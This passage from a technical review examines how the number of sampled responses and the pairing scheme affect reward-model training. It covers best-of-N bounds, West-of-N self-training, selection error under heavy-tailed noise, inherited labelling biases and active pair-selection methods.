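| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP did better than the two safety-focused datasets despite its smaller margins, which fits the theory. But PKU-SafeRLHF had about a quarter of HH-RLHF's connectivity, and accuracy on it was no lower. Connectivity is a worst case over every reward function the model could learn, and the true reward may not be near that worst case. The four datasets also differ in many other ways, so we can't tell from them how much connectivity matters.

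### The accuracy bound

Pukdee and colleagues combine the two effects in a lower bound on test accuracy. With high probability, for any threshold k above zero,

accuracy ≥ Pr( |log( F(y) / F(y′) )| ≥ k + M/N ) − D · C / ( N² k² λ )

The probability is the share of test pairs whose true margin is at least Nk. M allows for the bounded remainder in the margin formula. If the test compares two random responses from the base distribution and M/N is negligible, this share is e⁻ᵏ, or about 90% at k = 0.1.

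The subtracted term bounds the share of pairs on which the estimated margin is off by more than Nk. By Markov's inequality, this share is at most the average squared error divided by (Nk)². The average squared error is in turn at most D · C / λ, where λ is the connectivity, D is a constant, and C measures how easily the class of reward functions can overfit n pairs. C shrinks as n grows, so a larger N reduces the subtracted term more when there are few pairs than when there are many.

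The proof rests on strong assumptions. Like the closed-form rewards, it requires a perfect selector, no ties and an independent rejected response. The class of reward functions must be convex and bounded, which neural networks generally are not, and must contain the target reward exactly ("realizability"). The base distribution must also be able to produce every response in the test.

The last two assumptions matter most. The target's range grows with N, so a class that contains the target must allow larger scores, and C includes a factor that grows exponentially with the largest score allowed. In the example with 16 equally likely responses, going from N = 2 to N = 8 multiplies N² by 16 and raises this factor from 33 to about 1.7 billion. The bound shows which quantities are involved, but nobody could use it to calculate the best N.

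### Experiments on N and the number of pairs

In the synthetic experiment, 16 items served as both prompts and responses, and a two-layer network learned to score them from up to 131,072 pairs. Averaged over 20 random seeds, accuracy was higher with a larger N when there were few pairs. From 8,192 pairs onwards, N = 2 matched or beat every larger N, and at 131,072 pairs it beat N = 8 by up to 10 percentage points.

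The team predicted this crossover, but lost connectivity may not be the main cause, since by the calculation above N = 8 keeps at least half the connectivity of random pairs. The true score in this experiment is a cosine similarity, which lies between −1 and 1. If the trained network has the same form, as its description suggests, its margins can't exceed 2. The idealized rewards span 3.4 at N = 2 and 21 at N = 8, so such a network would fit the target badly at N = 8 however much data it got. A model that can't fit every comparison fits the frequent ones best, and at N = 8 most of these involve the top few items.

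The synthetic setting also repeats each comparison many times, whereas real preference data almost never repeats one. Sixteen prompts with 16 responses each allow only 1,920 different comparisons, so 131,072 pairs cover each one 68 times on average.

For the realistic experiment, Pukdee and colleagues took prompts from UltraFeedback and sampled responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used Skywork-Reward-V2, a strong open reward model, to pick the best and worst responses and to label the test pairs. Their own reward model was a single linear layer on top of a frozen copy of Llama, and they averaged results over three seeds. A larger N again helped when there were few pairs, and 2,048 pairs at N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs at N = 2. Best-versus-worst pairs beat best-versus-random pairs in small datasets and did about equally well in large ones. The broad pattern held for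 responses from Gemma, Qwen and Ministral models, with more variation between runs when there were few pairs.

With many pairs, N = 2 caught up with larger values but never overtook them, so the crossover did not appear. The team suggests that the UltraFeedback test pairs are not spread evenly over all possible responses, so connectivity may matter less. The experiment may also have stopped well short of the density at which the synthetic crossover appeared. For language data, then, the argument for a small N in large datasets is that it requires sampling fewer responses, and there is no evidence yet that it makes the reward model more accurate.

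### Scarce labels and cheap labels

Pukdee and colleagues recommend a larger N when labels are scarce, and a smaller N with more pairs when labels are cheap. Whether the first recommendation holds depends on what a label costs. Below is a comparison of the two datasets that gave equal accuracy.

| | 2,048 pairs, N = 16 | 8,192 pairs, N = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate sets | 2,048 | 8,192 |
| Responses to generate and read | 32,768 | 16,384 |
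| Two-way comparisons to find the best | 30,720 | 8,192 |

According to the paper, finding the best of N responses takes log₂ N comparisons, or four for N = 16. But four is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament, which takes 15 comparisons in all. If people are paid for each comparison or for reading time, the dataset with N = 16 is more expensive than the one with N = 2. It needs only a quarter as many choices, though, so it is cheaper if picking the best of 16 takes less than four times as long as picking the better of two. This may be true for images, the paper's own example, but it is unlikely for long answers, and a tired reader will also make more mistakes.

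A larger N makes more sense when prompts are scarce, such as in a specialist field with only 2,000 realistic questions. Even then, with N = 16, annotators make 15 comparisons per prompt, and best-versus-random keeps only one pair. InstructGPT's developers trained on every pair from their rankings. The experiment compared datasets with equal numbers of pairs, so it doesn't show whether N = 16 would still do well against a dataset that kept all the comparisons.

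When a reward model or an LLM judge supplies the labels, generating and scoring responses takes most of the compute, and both grow with the number of responses. The advice to use a small N and more prompts has direct support here, since N = 2 reached the same accuracy with half the responses. Common practice is similar. *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* (2025) builds best-versus-worst pairs from several samples per prompt and cites earlier work in which five samples were enough for significant gains. Those gains were in policies trained with DPO, and *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) reports that the quality of such policies can decline at large N.

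If errors are rare, the choice of pairing scheme matters as much as N. Suppose a model solves a maths problem 95% of the time. At N = 2, about 10% of pairs contain one correct and one wrong solution. Raising N to 16 lowers this share to about 5% for best-versus-random pairs, because the rejected response is still a nearly random draw. For best-versus-worst pairs, the share rises to 56%, because only one of the 16 solutions has to be wrong.

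### Between mass and the base distribution

A larger N widens every margin, but a developer can widen specific margins by changing the base distribution. Pukdee and colleagues define the "between mass" of two responses as the share of the base distribution that lies between them in quality. They advise making it as large as possible for the responses that are most important for the reward model to tell apart.

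They derive different advice for different uses. For safety, the base distribution should contain many mediocre responses, which fall between harmful and acceptable ones. For reasoning, it should contain many nearly correct solutions, so the sampled model should be able to come close without almost always being right. For general chat, responses should range from middling to good.

Between mass is only part of what sets the margin. With an independent rejected response, the main part of the margin equals

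N · log( 1 + between mass / F(y′) )

where y′ is the worse response. Responses at quantiles 0.1 and 0.5 have the same between mass as responses at 0.5 and 0.9, but the log-quantile reward puts the lower pair nearly three times as far apart. A model that writes many terrible answers therefore narrows the margins among good ones, even if it leaves the between mass unchanged. The log-odds reward doesn't have this asymmetry.

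To test the principle, the team reshaped the sampled model's response distribution. They chose a band covering 30% of responses by reward score, centred on the 15th, 30th, 50th, 70th or 85th percentile, and then accepted or discarded samples to make the band more or less common. The procedure they describe would raise its share to about 68% or lower it to about 8%. They made 512 best-versus-random pairs with N = 4 from each reshaped distribution and averaged the results over ten seeds.

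The clearest result was on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, where adding responses around the 15th percentile improved accuracy and adding responses around the 85th reduced it substantially. This fits the between-mass account, but a simpler explanation is that the test concerns harmful responses, and adding low-scoring responses gives the reward model more examples of them.

The evidence for mathematics is harder to interpret. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, accuracy improved when the team made medium-scoring responses rarer and fell when they made high-scoring ones more common. The team's explanation is that the model was already strong. Its responses clustered around a score of 25, which was also the average for correct solutions in the test, while wrong solutions averaged about 15. A medium score for this model was therefore already typical of a correct solution. The principle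 seems to favour adding low-scoring responses, but the reported gain came from making medium-scoring ones rarer.

The GSM8K test set also leaves out some of the most important cases. Skywork-Reward-V2 often scored wrong solutions above correct ones, so the team kept only pairs in which the correct solution scored at least 2 points higher. This removed the near misses that the selector had misranked, and near misses are the reason for the advice about reasoning.

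For general chat, accuracy fell when the team concentrated responses around the 30th, 50th or 85th percentile, and rose when they thinned out responses in the same region. They call the evidence from the score distributions weaker but compatible. The principle is still a hypothesis, though a reasonable one with one fairly clear success, because the team used ten reshaped distributions for each dataset and their explanations differ between datasets.

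### Choosing the model to sample

*Nemotron-Cascade* looked for hard comparisons by using bad responses from its stronger model. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) goes further and trains a separate model to write plausible wrong solutions, which serve as the rejected responses. The paper uses these solutions to train a policy with DPO, so it is only indirectly relevant to reward models.

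Near misses are only useful if their labels are right. *AceMath* (2024), which describes a family of mathematical models, avoided them when training its reward model. It ranked solutions with an existing reward model, drew correct ones from the 14 highest-scoring and wrong ones from the 14 lowest-scoring, and got better results than with random picks. Automatic answer checkers sometimes mark a correct solution as wrong because it writes the answer in an unexpected form, so a high-scoring "wrong" solution was too likely to be a correct one with a bad label. If the labels are noisy, it is probably best to start with clear contrasts and add near misses once someone has checked them.

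The choice of sampled model can also affect which models' responses the reward model favours. *RewardBench 2* found that reward models trained on Tülu preference data, which includes responses from the Tülu starting model, favoured Tülu responses more than reward models trained on another dataset did. Reward models also slightly favoured responses from the language model they were built on, whichever data they had trained on. Sampling from several models may weaken the bias that comes from the training data, but Pukdee and colleagues sampled from one model at a time, so their experiments don't test this.

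Before collecting any labels, a developer can get some guidance by sampling from each candidate model on a few hundred prompts and checking where the responses fall. For a maths reward model, a sampler that solves nearly every problem or almost none gives few useful pairs. A developer can also reshape a model's output, but making a band more common as Pukdee and colleagues did takes about 2.3 generations for each response kept and a scorer already reliable enough to find the band.

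### From the reward model to the policy

Pukdee and colleagues train no policy, and they list the effects on policy optimization and repeated rounds of training as open questions. A small gain in accuracy on stored pairs may disappear once a policy is trained to maximize the reward. N also changes the scale of the reward, so a fair test would have to adjust the KL penalty for each N. They also used the same reward model to select responses and to test the results, so their results for larger N don't include the effect of selection errors.

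*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) provides some of the missing evidence. It varies the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000, trains reward models of three sizes, and measures true quality with a 70B gold reward model as optimization proceeds. But it splits 600 samples per prompt into 300 separate pairs instead of selecting the best of N. An experiment that varied both N and the number of pairs, then trained policies on the resulting rewards, would test whether the recommendations hold.

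The log-quantile reward flattens among the best responses, which suggests that the best base distribution changes during training. Even at N = 16, the rewards for responses at the 99th and 99.9th percentiles of the starting model's output differ by only 0.14, which corresponds to a 53% preference for the better one. The gap is small because almost none of the starting model's responses lie between them, and raising N widens it slowly. Sampling from a model that often writes responses of that quality would produce a much wider gap at the same N.

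## What happens when an imperfect model picks the best and the worst?

The theory so far assumes a selector that never errs. When a real selector picks the best and worst responses, their scores are so far apart that small errors rarely reverse their order. But picking the highest score from many responses also favours any response that the selector overrates.

### West-of-N

Pace and colleagues ran the first study of best-versus-worst pairs for reward models. Their five-step method, West-of-N, is a form of self-training, in which a "teacher" model labels data for a "student".

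1. Train the teacher on existing preferences. It reads two responses together and estimates the probability that the first is better.
2. For each unlabelled prompt, sample 64 responses from the starting model.
3. Run a knockout tournament. After a first round of 32 random pairs, winners face winners and losers face losers until one of each remains. This takes 94 comparisons, whereas comparing every pair would take 2,016.
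4. Record the final winner as chosen and the final loser as rejected. Optionally, discard pairs about which the teacher is unsure, or whose responses the starting model would rarely write.
5. Train the student on an equal mix of the original pairs and the new ones. The student scores one response at a time, as reinforcement learning requires.

The team used 11B T5 models to test this on Reddit summaries (the TL;DR dataset) and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues, and Gemma 2B to test it on UltraFeedback. In the main experiments, they trained the teacher on half of the human comparisons and made new pairs from the prompts in the other half, so they could compare the new pairs with the held-out human labels. These are the results on TL;DR for different kinds of added pairs.

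| Student's training data | Accuracy on human pairs | Win rate of best-of-64 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the human comparisons | 70.9% | 85.2% |
| The same, plus self-labelled random pairs (N = 2) | 70.2% | 85.0% |
| The same, plus best-versus-random pairs | 69.5% | 87.0% |
| The same, plus best-versus-worst pairs | 72.5% | 90.4% |

Pace and colleagues report that accuracy rose by up to about 2.3%, compared with about 1% from doubling the human data in earlier research. On TL;DR, accuracy rose by 1.6 percentage points, which is 2.3% of the starting 70.9%, so the 2.3% may be a relative gain. The new pairs helped at least as much as the human labels from the other half of the data. They also helped more than two other kinds of synthetic pairs, one labelled by an LLM and the other generated with contrasting prompts. Policies trained with the new reward models also improved.

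The teacher's own accuracy on TL;DR was also 72.5%, so the student only matched its teacher. Part of the gain probably comes from passing on the accuracy of a teacher that can read both responses together, since the gains were smaller with a teacher that scored responses separately.

The researchers credit better labels and on-policy responses. The responses in the human comparisons came from other models, and the starting model was orders of magnitude less likely to write them than the new responses. But adding the self-labelled random pairs, which were also on-policy, made the student slightly worse, so on-policy responses were not enough without selection.

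Filtering by the teacher's confidence improved both accuracy and the win rate. Removing the pairs that the starting model was least likely to write raised accuracy by less but gave better best-of-64 answers. Repeating the whole procedure with samples from the trained policy lowered accuracy on human pairs but improved best-of-64 answers further, which suggests that on-policy pairs help with the responses a reward model will actually score.

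The gains grew with N up to 64, the largest value tested. The researchers had expected that a large enough N might exploit the teacher's errors, but saw no sign of it.

### A guarantee that depends on the worst error

Pace and colleagues support the method with a theorem. Suppose that on every possible pair, the teacher's estimate of the preference probability is within ε of the true one. Then, as N grows without limit,

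P(people prefer the selected best to the selected worst) ≥ 1 − 2ε

The proof starts with a pair on which everyone agrees, so its true probability is 1. The teacher's estimates are off by at most ε, so its estimate for this pair is at least 1 − ε. The tournament selects the pair with the highest estimate, so the selected pair's estimate is also at least 1 − ε, and its true probability is at least 1 − 2ε.

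The proof requires such a unanimous pair. If the most lopsided pair splits 90–10, the same steps guarantee only 0.9 − 2ε. With ε = 0.05, the guarantee falls from 90% to 80%.

More seriously, the guarantee assumes that the error is small on every pair. If the teacher is off by 0.5 on a single pair, ε is at least 0.5 and the guarantee is vacuous, even if every other estimate is perfect. Average accuracy is a poor guide to this largest error. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) points out that errors in preference data depend on the example, with more disagreement on complex or ambiguous prompts.

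Selection also makes the largest errors more common in the data. If the teacher greatly overrates one response in 1,000, a random pair includes such a response 0.2% of the time, and a set of 64 includes one 6% of the time. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect with the density N uᴺ⁻¹ from the closed-form rewards, where u is now the response's quantile by score instead of by true quality. At N = 64, nearly half of the winners come from the top 1% of scores. A selector can be wrong about most of that 1% with almost no effect on its average accuracy.

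A weaker but more realistic assumption limits the average error. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) prove a bound that multiplies the reward model's root-mean-square error by a factor that grows as selection distorts the distribution. For the top-scoring response of N, this factor is N / √(2N − 1), or 1.2 at N = 2 and 5.7 at N = 64. That is a worst case, in which the errors are concentrated among the responses that selection favours. According to *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), two judges with the same average error can likewise have different effects on a policy trained with their labels, because the effect depends on which sampled pairs they get wrong.

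### How much of the winner's lead is error

Suppose a response's score is its true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed with variance 1. A selector that uses this score would rank 75% of random pairs correctly, close to the 72.5% that Pace and colleagues' teacher achieved against noisy human labels.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for this case:

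expected quality lead = score lead × Var(quality) / ( Var(quality) + Var(error) )

When quality and error have equal variances, on average half of the difference between a response's score and the mean score comes from quality and half from error. The highest-scoring of 64 responses is on average 3.3 above the mean in score but only 1.7 above the mean in quality. The split is the same for every N because it doesn't depend on how the response came to have a high score.

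True quality still increases with N, so this kind of error makes selection less useful but never harmful. Gao and colleagues, however, saw true quality fall under strong optimization and concluded that real reward models must have other kinds of error.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the split between real improvement and error in a different setting. They had Qwen models propose new versions of their own instructions, then picked the version that scored best on a small set of questions. With 16 questions, between 1% and 51% of the winner's measured lead over the average candidate remained on held-out questions. This error comes from using few questions, so unlike a reward model's biases, it shrinks when the developer adds more. Reducing each winner's lead by the estimated share of error brought the average within 0.6 percentage points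 of the held-out result, compared with 5.0 points without the correction.

Their model separates the errors specific to each candidate from an error that all candidates share. The shared error can exaggerate the measured improvement, but it can't change which candidate wins. The arbitrary constant in a reward model's scores for each prompt doesn't change the winner either, because it is also the same for every candidate.

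### Rare but large errors

The split changes if errors are usually small but occasionally very large. Suppose the selector scores 99% of responses perfectly but adds 10 points to the other 1%, perhaps because they contain a phrase it overrates. The variance of this error is 0.99, almost the same as before, but the selector ranks 99% of random pairs correctly, which is much better than the first selector. The table gives the average result of choosing the highest-scoring response.

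| N | Normal error: winner's true quality | Normal error: share of lead that is error | Rare flaw: winner's true quality | Rare flaw: share of lead that is error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 | 50% | 0.6 | 15% |
| 8 | 1.0 | 50% | 1.3 | 34% |
| 64 | 1.7 | 50% | 1.3 | 78% |
| 256 | 2.0 | 50% | 0.8 | 92% |

At N = 64, the candidate set contains an overrated response 47% of the time, and the model almost always picks that response as the best. The true quality of the chosen response peaks at about 1.5, when N is between 16 and 32, and then falls.

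Errors are heavy-tailed if extreme values are much more common than under a normal or exponential distribution. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers responses whose score exceeds some threshold. If the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavy tail, the average quality of these responses returns to that of an unselected response as the threshold rises, and in the limit their score advantage comes entirely from error. If the error's tail is instead lighter than any exponential and quality has no upper limit, average quality rises without limit.

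Gui and colleagues extend this to quality with an upper limit. As N grows, the winner's quality approaches that limit if the errors are normal, levels off below it if they are Laplace, and returns to the average if they are heavy-tailed. They tested Student-t errors, which have heavier tails with fewer degrees of freedom. With 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, the winner's quality began to fall before N = 512 at every tested correlation between score and quality. With 30, any decline would start beyond N = 512.

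Selection can also fail when errors are normally distributed. If the errors vary most for bad responses, a very high score is more likely to belong to a bad response with a large positive error than to a good one. Gui and colleagues prove that selection can then do worse than picking at random. In their simulations, one selector had a ranking accuracy of 83%, yet its picks got worse at large N.

The evidence on real reward models is more reassuring. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat with the Starling 7B reward model, and the scores looked roughly normal. This suggests that the errors are light-tailed but does not prove it, since the researchers could not observe the errors directly. Gui and colleagues studied 65 combinations of task and reward model, with 32 responses per prompt and answers that could be checked automatically. Failures among the top-scoring responses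 were rare and occurred only in code generation.

Withholding information from the reward model also produced a failure. A Tülu reward model picked answers to competition mathematics problems from the MATH-500 dataset. When the model was given both the question and the answer, the accuracy of its picks peaked at N = 64 and showed no statistically clear decline by N = 256. When it was given only the answer, accuracy peaked at N = 4 and had fallen by 6 percentage points by N = 256.

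*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) gives another reason best-of-N may be safer than training a policy. A trained policy can in theory get an arbitrarily high average reward by occasionally writing a response with an enormous score, while its KL divergence from the original model stays close to zero. Best-of-N makes no response more than N times as likely, and for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards its average score grows only as a power of log N. The danger therefore grows fairly slowly with N, but a bound on the score doesn't guarantee good responses.

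Gui and colleagues suggest checking a selector before choosing N. A developer takes responses whose correctness is known and compares the top-scoring ones with the average. If the top-scoring responses are worse, the developer chooses a limit on N using half the data and tests it on the rest. In their experiments, this check was about as good as ordinary ranking accuracy at predicting where a limit would help. Its advantage is that it examines the part of the score range from which best-of-N pairs take their chosen responses.

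### Correct labels and inherited biases

Pace and colleagues asked GPT-4 to check the labels of their best-versus-worst pairs. The labels became more accurate as N grew, and eventually more accurate than human comparisons that annotators were confident about. In the normal-error example, best-versus-worst labels also become more accurate, rising from 75% correct at N = 2 to about 96% at N = 8 and about 99.9% at N = 64, because errors rarely reverse the wider score gap. Best-versus-random labels reach only about 91% at N = 64, which could be one reason these pairs reduced accuracy on TL;DR.

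These figures hold whether or not the errors are random. Suppose the selector's score is quality plus length, again independent and each with variance 1. Best-versus-worst labels at N = 64 are still right about 99.9% of the time. But quality and length count equally in the score, so the chosen response is also the longer one in about 99.9% of pairs.

Nothing in these pairs trains the student to treat quality and length differently. If the selector's errors are unrelated to the text, the student can't predict them, and they average out over enough pairs. But if the errors depend on length, the student can predict them easily and will learn to reward length as much as quality. Checking the labels, as Pace and colleagues did with GPT-4, would not distinguish the two datasets, because their label accuracy is the same.

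The rare flaw is just as hard to detect this way. More than 99% of the labels are correct at N = 64, because even a mediocre response is usually better than the worst of 64. But the overrated phrase occurs in 47% of the chosen responses and almost none of the rejected ones, compared with 1% of all responses, so the student would learn to give it a high reward.

Random errors in the labels are much less harmful. If a share ρ of labels flip at random, a response that should win with probability p wins in a share

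ρ + (1 − 2ρ) p

of the recorded comparisons. With ρ = 0.3, a 90–10 preference becomes 66–34. The margin shrinks from 2.2 to 0.7, but the better response still wins most of the time.

Experiments broadly agree that reward models can still learn from noisy labels. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), the margins of reward models trained on HH-RLHF shrank steadily as the researchers flipped more labels, but the accuracy of a DeBERTa model stayed above 61% until more than 30% of labels were flipped. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that making half of the training labels arbitrary lowered a model's RewardBench score from 0.843 to 0.757. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, the researchers drew 300,000 labels at random from the Bradley-Terry model, so 33.6% of them disagreed with the gold reward model's ranking, but performance still followed roughly the same scaling trend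 as with clean labels.

Random errors can still strengthen a bias indirectly. *Aligning to Illusions* increased the share of flipped labels from zero to half, and the correlation between reward and length rose from 0.16 to 0.39. When half the labels were flipped, they carried no information about quality, and the model ranked responses largely by length.

A consistent bias doesn't average out. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers conditions, such as those shared by a group of raters, that push many judgements in the same direction. If such conditions move a preference from 50% to 53%, the learned margin moves from 0 to 0.12. This shift is small for one pair, but if it occurs across a class of prompts, the reward model will consistently favour one style of answer. Collecting more labels from the same raters only makes the estimate of the biased preference more precise.

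Models also inherit biases from other models. *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) finds that judges trained on GPT-4's labels and feedback pick up GPT-4's preference for its own responses. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) finds that verbosity and other surface features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the choices of trained preference models and −0.12 with those of people. A selector with such biases would pass them on to the student, and best-versus-worst selection would put the most extreme examples into the training data.

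*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that suppressing one bias can redirect optimization towards many others, including agreement with the user, overconfidence and invented supporting details. It also cites experiments in which two methods of reducing length bias lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people preferred the longer answer. Length is sometimes a sign of quality, so a correction that ignores this removes useful information.

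To find out whether a student rewards length or quality, a developer needs pairs in which the shorter response is better. If the selector overrates length, best-versus-worst data with a large N contains very few such pairs, so the developer would have to find them separately and ask people to label them.

### Reward models that train on their own choices

Self-training often runs for several rounds, with each student becoming the next teacher. Most methods filter the labels. *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training* (2024) keeps only those above a confidence threshold, because training on all of a model's own predictions would reproduce the model. *GRAM-R²* (2025) trains a reward model that writes out its reasoning. It runs three rounds, each starting with 750,000 unlabelled examples and keeping 500,000 after filtering by format and confidence.

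Like a larger N, confidence filtering reduces random errors by keeping pairs with wide score gaps, but neither method corrects the selector's biases. A selector that overrates length will be most confident about pairs in which the better response is also much longer.

*ConsistRM* (2026) instead compares each new label with the labels the model gave the same example in earlier rounds. This should remove labels that change because of noise in training. But a stable bias would pass this check, because it produces the same wrong label every time.

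Other methods use information from outside the loop. *PerSPL* (2026), which learns the preferences of individual users, includes human comparisons in every round and uses only these to calibrate the model's confidence. It also restarts the reward model from random weights each round, so that errors can persist only through the labels. *Fake it till You Make it* (2025) trains a reward model for image generation, using a fixed set of target images as the positive examples. The reward model improved with each round, but the gains became marginal after several rounds.

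Experiments show that policies trained without such an anchor can deteriorate. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) treated a model's most common answer to a problem as the correct one, and training increasingly rewarded agreement even when that answer was wrong. Taking the labels from a fixed earlier version of the model made training more stable, with similar performance. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested rewards based on majority votes and on the model's own confidence, and all but one of the models failed in some way under prolonged training. Reward models may deteriorate more slowly, because they only score the answers they are given and can't change them to suit a faulty reward, as policies can.

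## Are there better pairs to label than the best and the worst?

New labels from people can correct a selector's errors, but they are expensive, so developers need to decide which pairs to have labelled. People rarely make mistakes when comparing the best and the worst of N responses, because almost everyone agrees on which is better. That agreement also makes the label easy to predict, so it adds little information.

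### How much information one label gives

In *Reviving The Classics*, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) measure how informative a pair is using Fisher information. After n labels, the standard error of an estimate is about 1/√(n × information per label), so pairs with twice the information need half as many labels for the same precision.

The simplest case is a one-dimensional quality scale. Suppose a developer knows how far apart responses are on the scale but not how strongly people's preferences depend on it. If the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, one label gives

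information = d² · p · (1 − p)

where d is the reward gap and p is the chance that the better response wins. The factor p(1 − p) is the variance of the label, which is largest when people split evenly and close to zero when they all agree. The factor d² reflects leverage, because a given error in the scale shifts the margin more for a wide pair than for a narrow one.

| Reward gap d | People who prefer the better response | Information per label | Labels needed for a 10% standard error |
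|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | 510 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.44 | 230 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.28 | 350 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.09 | 1,130 |

A pair on which about 92% of people agree gives the most information. Shen and colleagues compare pairs with the widest gap in quality to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, where we learn little from the result about how good either player is.

*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that the best pair to label depends on what the developer wants to estimate. A label's information about the gap d between two responses is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the labeller prefers the first response. This peaks at an even split. Its information about the scale is d²p(1 − p). The paper also considers inattentive labellers. If a labeller's choices reflect only half of the true gap, each label near an even split gives a quarter as much information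 about it. The developer can't tell from labels on that pair alone whether the gap is small or the labeller is careless.

This seems to contradict Pukdee and colleagues' result that wide margins make a reward easier to learn. But with their perfect selector, a larger N also widens the margins between test responses. When people label new pairs, choosing more extreme pairs leaves the test margins unchanged and only affects how informative each label is.

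The most useful N for human labels therefore depends on how much the responses vary. If the true rewards on a prompt are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the best and worst of five responses are 2.3 apart on average, close to the ideal gap. The best and worst of 64 are 4.7 apart on average, and a label on a pair that far apart gives 0.20 of information, about the same as a label on a pair 1 apart. If the standard deviation is 2, two random responses are 2.3 apart on average. The best and worst of 64 are then 9.4 apart, and the information from a label falls below 0.01.

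### Responses that differ in many ways

Real responses differ in many features at once, so the information is a matrix. Each labelled pair adds to this matrix p(1 − p) times the outer product of the pair's feature difference with itself. Shen and colleagues take the features from the reward model's last hidden layer. A thousand pairs that differ only in length add plenty of information about length but none about accuracy.

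Their preferred rule, D-optimal design, picks the batch of pairs that maximizes the determinant of this matrix. The determinant is zero if any direction has no information, so the rule favours varied differences as well as moderate gaps. They tested two versions of it against six other rules, using responses from three language models and gold reward models as labellers. Compared with the other rules, both versions ranked responses more accurately, picked better answers from sets of 500, and varied less between runs. The other rules included one that picks the pairs closest to a tie and one that picks the pairs with the widest predicted gaps. The second is the closest of these to labelling the best and the worst.

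Letting labellers compare responses to different prompts improved every rule. These comparisons also provide evidence about the constant in each prompt's rewards, which pairs from the same prompt leave arbitrary. A gold reward model can make such comparisons easily, but a person may struggle to say whether a good poem is better than a correct sum.

### Choosing pairs for their effect on the policy

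An error in the reward does little harm if it doesn't change what the policy writes. Han and colleagues therefore judge a set of pairs by the policy it produces. They generate a large pool of responses from the starting model and choose the whole batch of pairs before collecting any labels, which suits the way companies usually organize annotation. The policy then trains on the labels with DPO. They show that its shortfall from the best possible policy, under the KL-penalized objective, depends on the choice of pairs through

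trace( I · Σ⁻¹ ) / n

where n is the number of labels. The matrix Σ describes how well the chosen pairs measure each direction in which the policy's parameters could be wrong. The matrix I describes how much an error in each direction would change the policy's output, and so how costly it would be.

Suppose, for example, that there are only two directions, correctness and tone, and that an error in correctness counts four times as much as an error in tone. Each pair differs by one unit in one of them. If a share q of the labels goes to pairs that differ in correctness, the trace is 4/q + 1/(1 − q). An even split gives 10, and the best split, with two-thirds of the labels on correctness, gives 9. Putting every label on correctness would leave the error in tone unbounded.

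Han and colleagues prove that, with enough labels, the shortfall of DPO is at most a constant times this expression. They also prove that no method of estimating the policy can have an average shortfall below a smaller constant times the same expression. The bounds therefore match up to constants, but those constants hide the factor p(1 − p), which Σ leaves out and which at a gap of 6 is only a hundredth of its value at a tie. The proof can absorb this factor into a constant because it assumes that scores are bounded, which keeps p(1 − p) above a fixed positive value. The criterion can therefore overrate pairs with very wide gaps.

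The ideal choice of pairs also depends on the optimal policy, which nobody knows in advance. The researchers use the starting model instead and prove that this does little harm if the optimal policy is close to the starting model. In simulations, this substitute did almost as well as the true optimum. Ordinary sampling from the starting model performed poorly and barely improved with more labels. The simulated starting model strongly favoured a few responses, so this problem is probably milder for long answers, which rarely repeat.

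In another simulation, with 16 candidates for each of 200 prompts, the method's shortfall was 4–44% smaller than that of Dope, an earlier experimental-design method. The method also did better than arbitrary pair selection in experiments with real language models. With 175 labels on film reviews, it gave GPT-2 Large a higher reward at the same KL divergence. On Anthropic's dialogue data, the team used it to select 50% or 60% of 160,800 existing pairs to train a 2.8B Pythia model, and GPT-4.1 preferred the resulting answers more often than those from an arbitrary subset of the same size. These results show that the choice of pairs matters, but none of the language-model experiments includes best-versus-worst pairs.

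### Sampling different responses

Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *PILAF*, change how the model generates the responses in the first place. They start from a mismatch between the preference loss and the objective that RLHF is meant to maximize. In the gradient of the loss, the weight on a pair is

σ(true gap) − σ(estimated gap)

while in the gradient of the objective it is the true gap minus the estimated gap. Suppose the estimate is too small by 1. If the true gap is 1, the loss gives this error a weight of 0.23. If the true gap is 5, the weight is 0.011, about 20 times smaller, although the error in the reward is the same.

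Sampling can correct this by producing each pair with a frequency proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)), where p now comes from the estimated gap d. For the Bradley-Terry model,

1 / ( p(1 − p) ) = 2 + eᵈ + e⁻ᵈ

and this identity leads to a recipe with two parts. The constant 2 corresponds to drawing both responses from the current policy. The exponential terms correspond to drawing one response from a version of the policy tilted towards responses with a high estimated reward, and the other from a version tilted towards those with a low one. With this sampling and a suitable weight on each prompt, the two gradients point in the same direction, apart from a second-order error.

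PILAF simplifies this by using each part of the recipe for half of the pairs. It estimates the reward with DPO's implicit reward, which is β times the log ratio between the current policy and the starting model. To produce the tilted versions, PILAF moves the policy's next-token scores slightly further from the starting model's scores for one response and slightly back towards them for the other. Each pair requires one comparison from the labeller and an average of three forward passes per token position instead of two.

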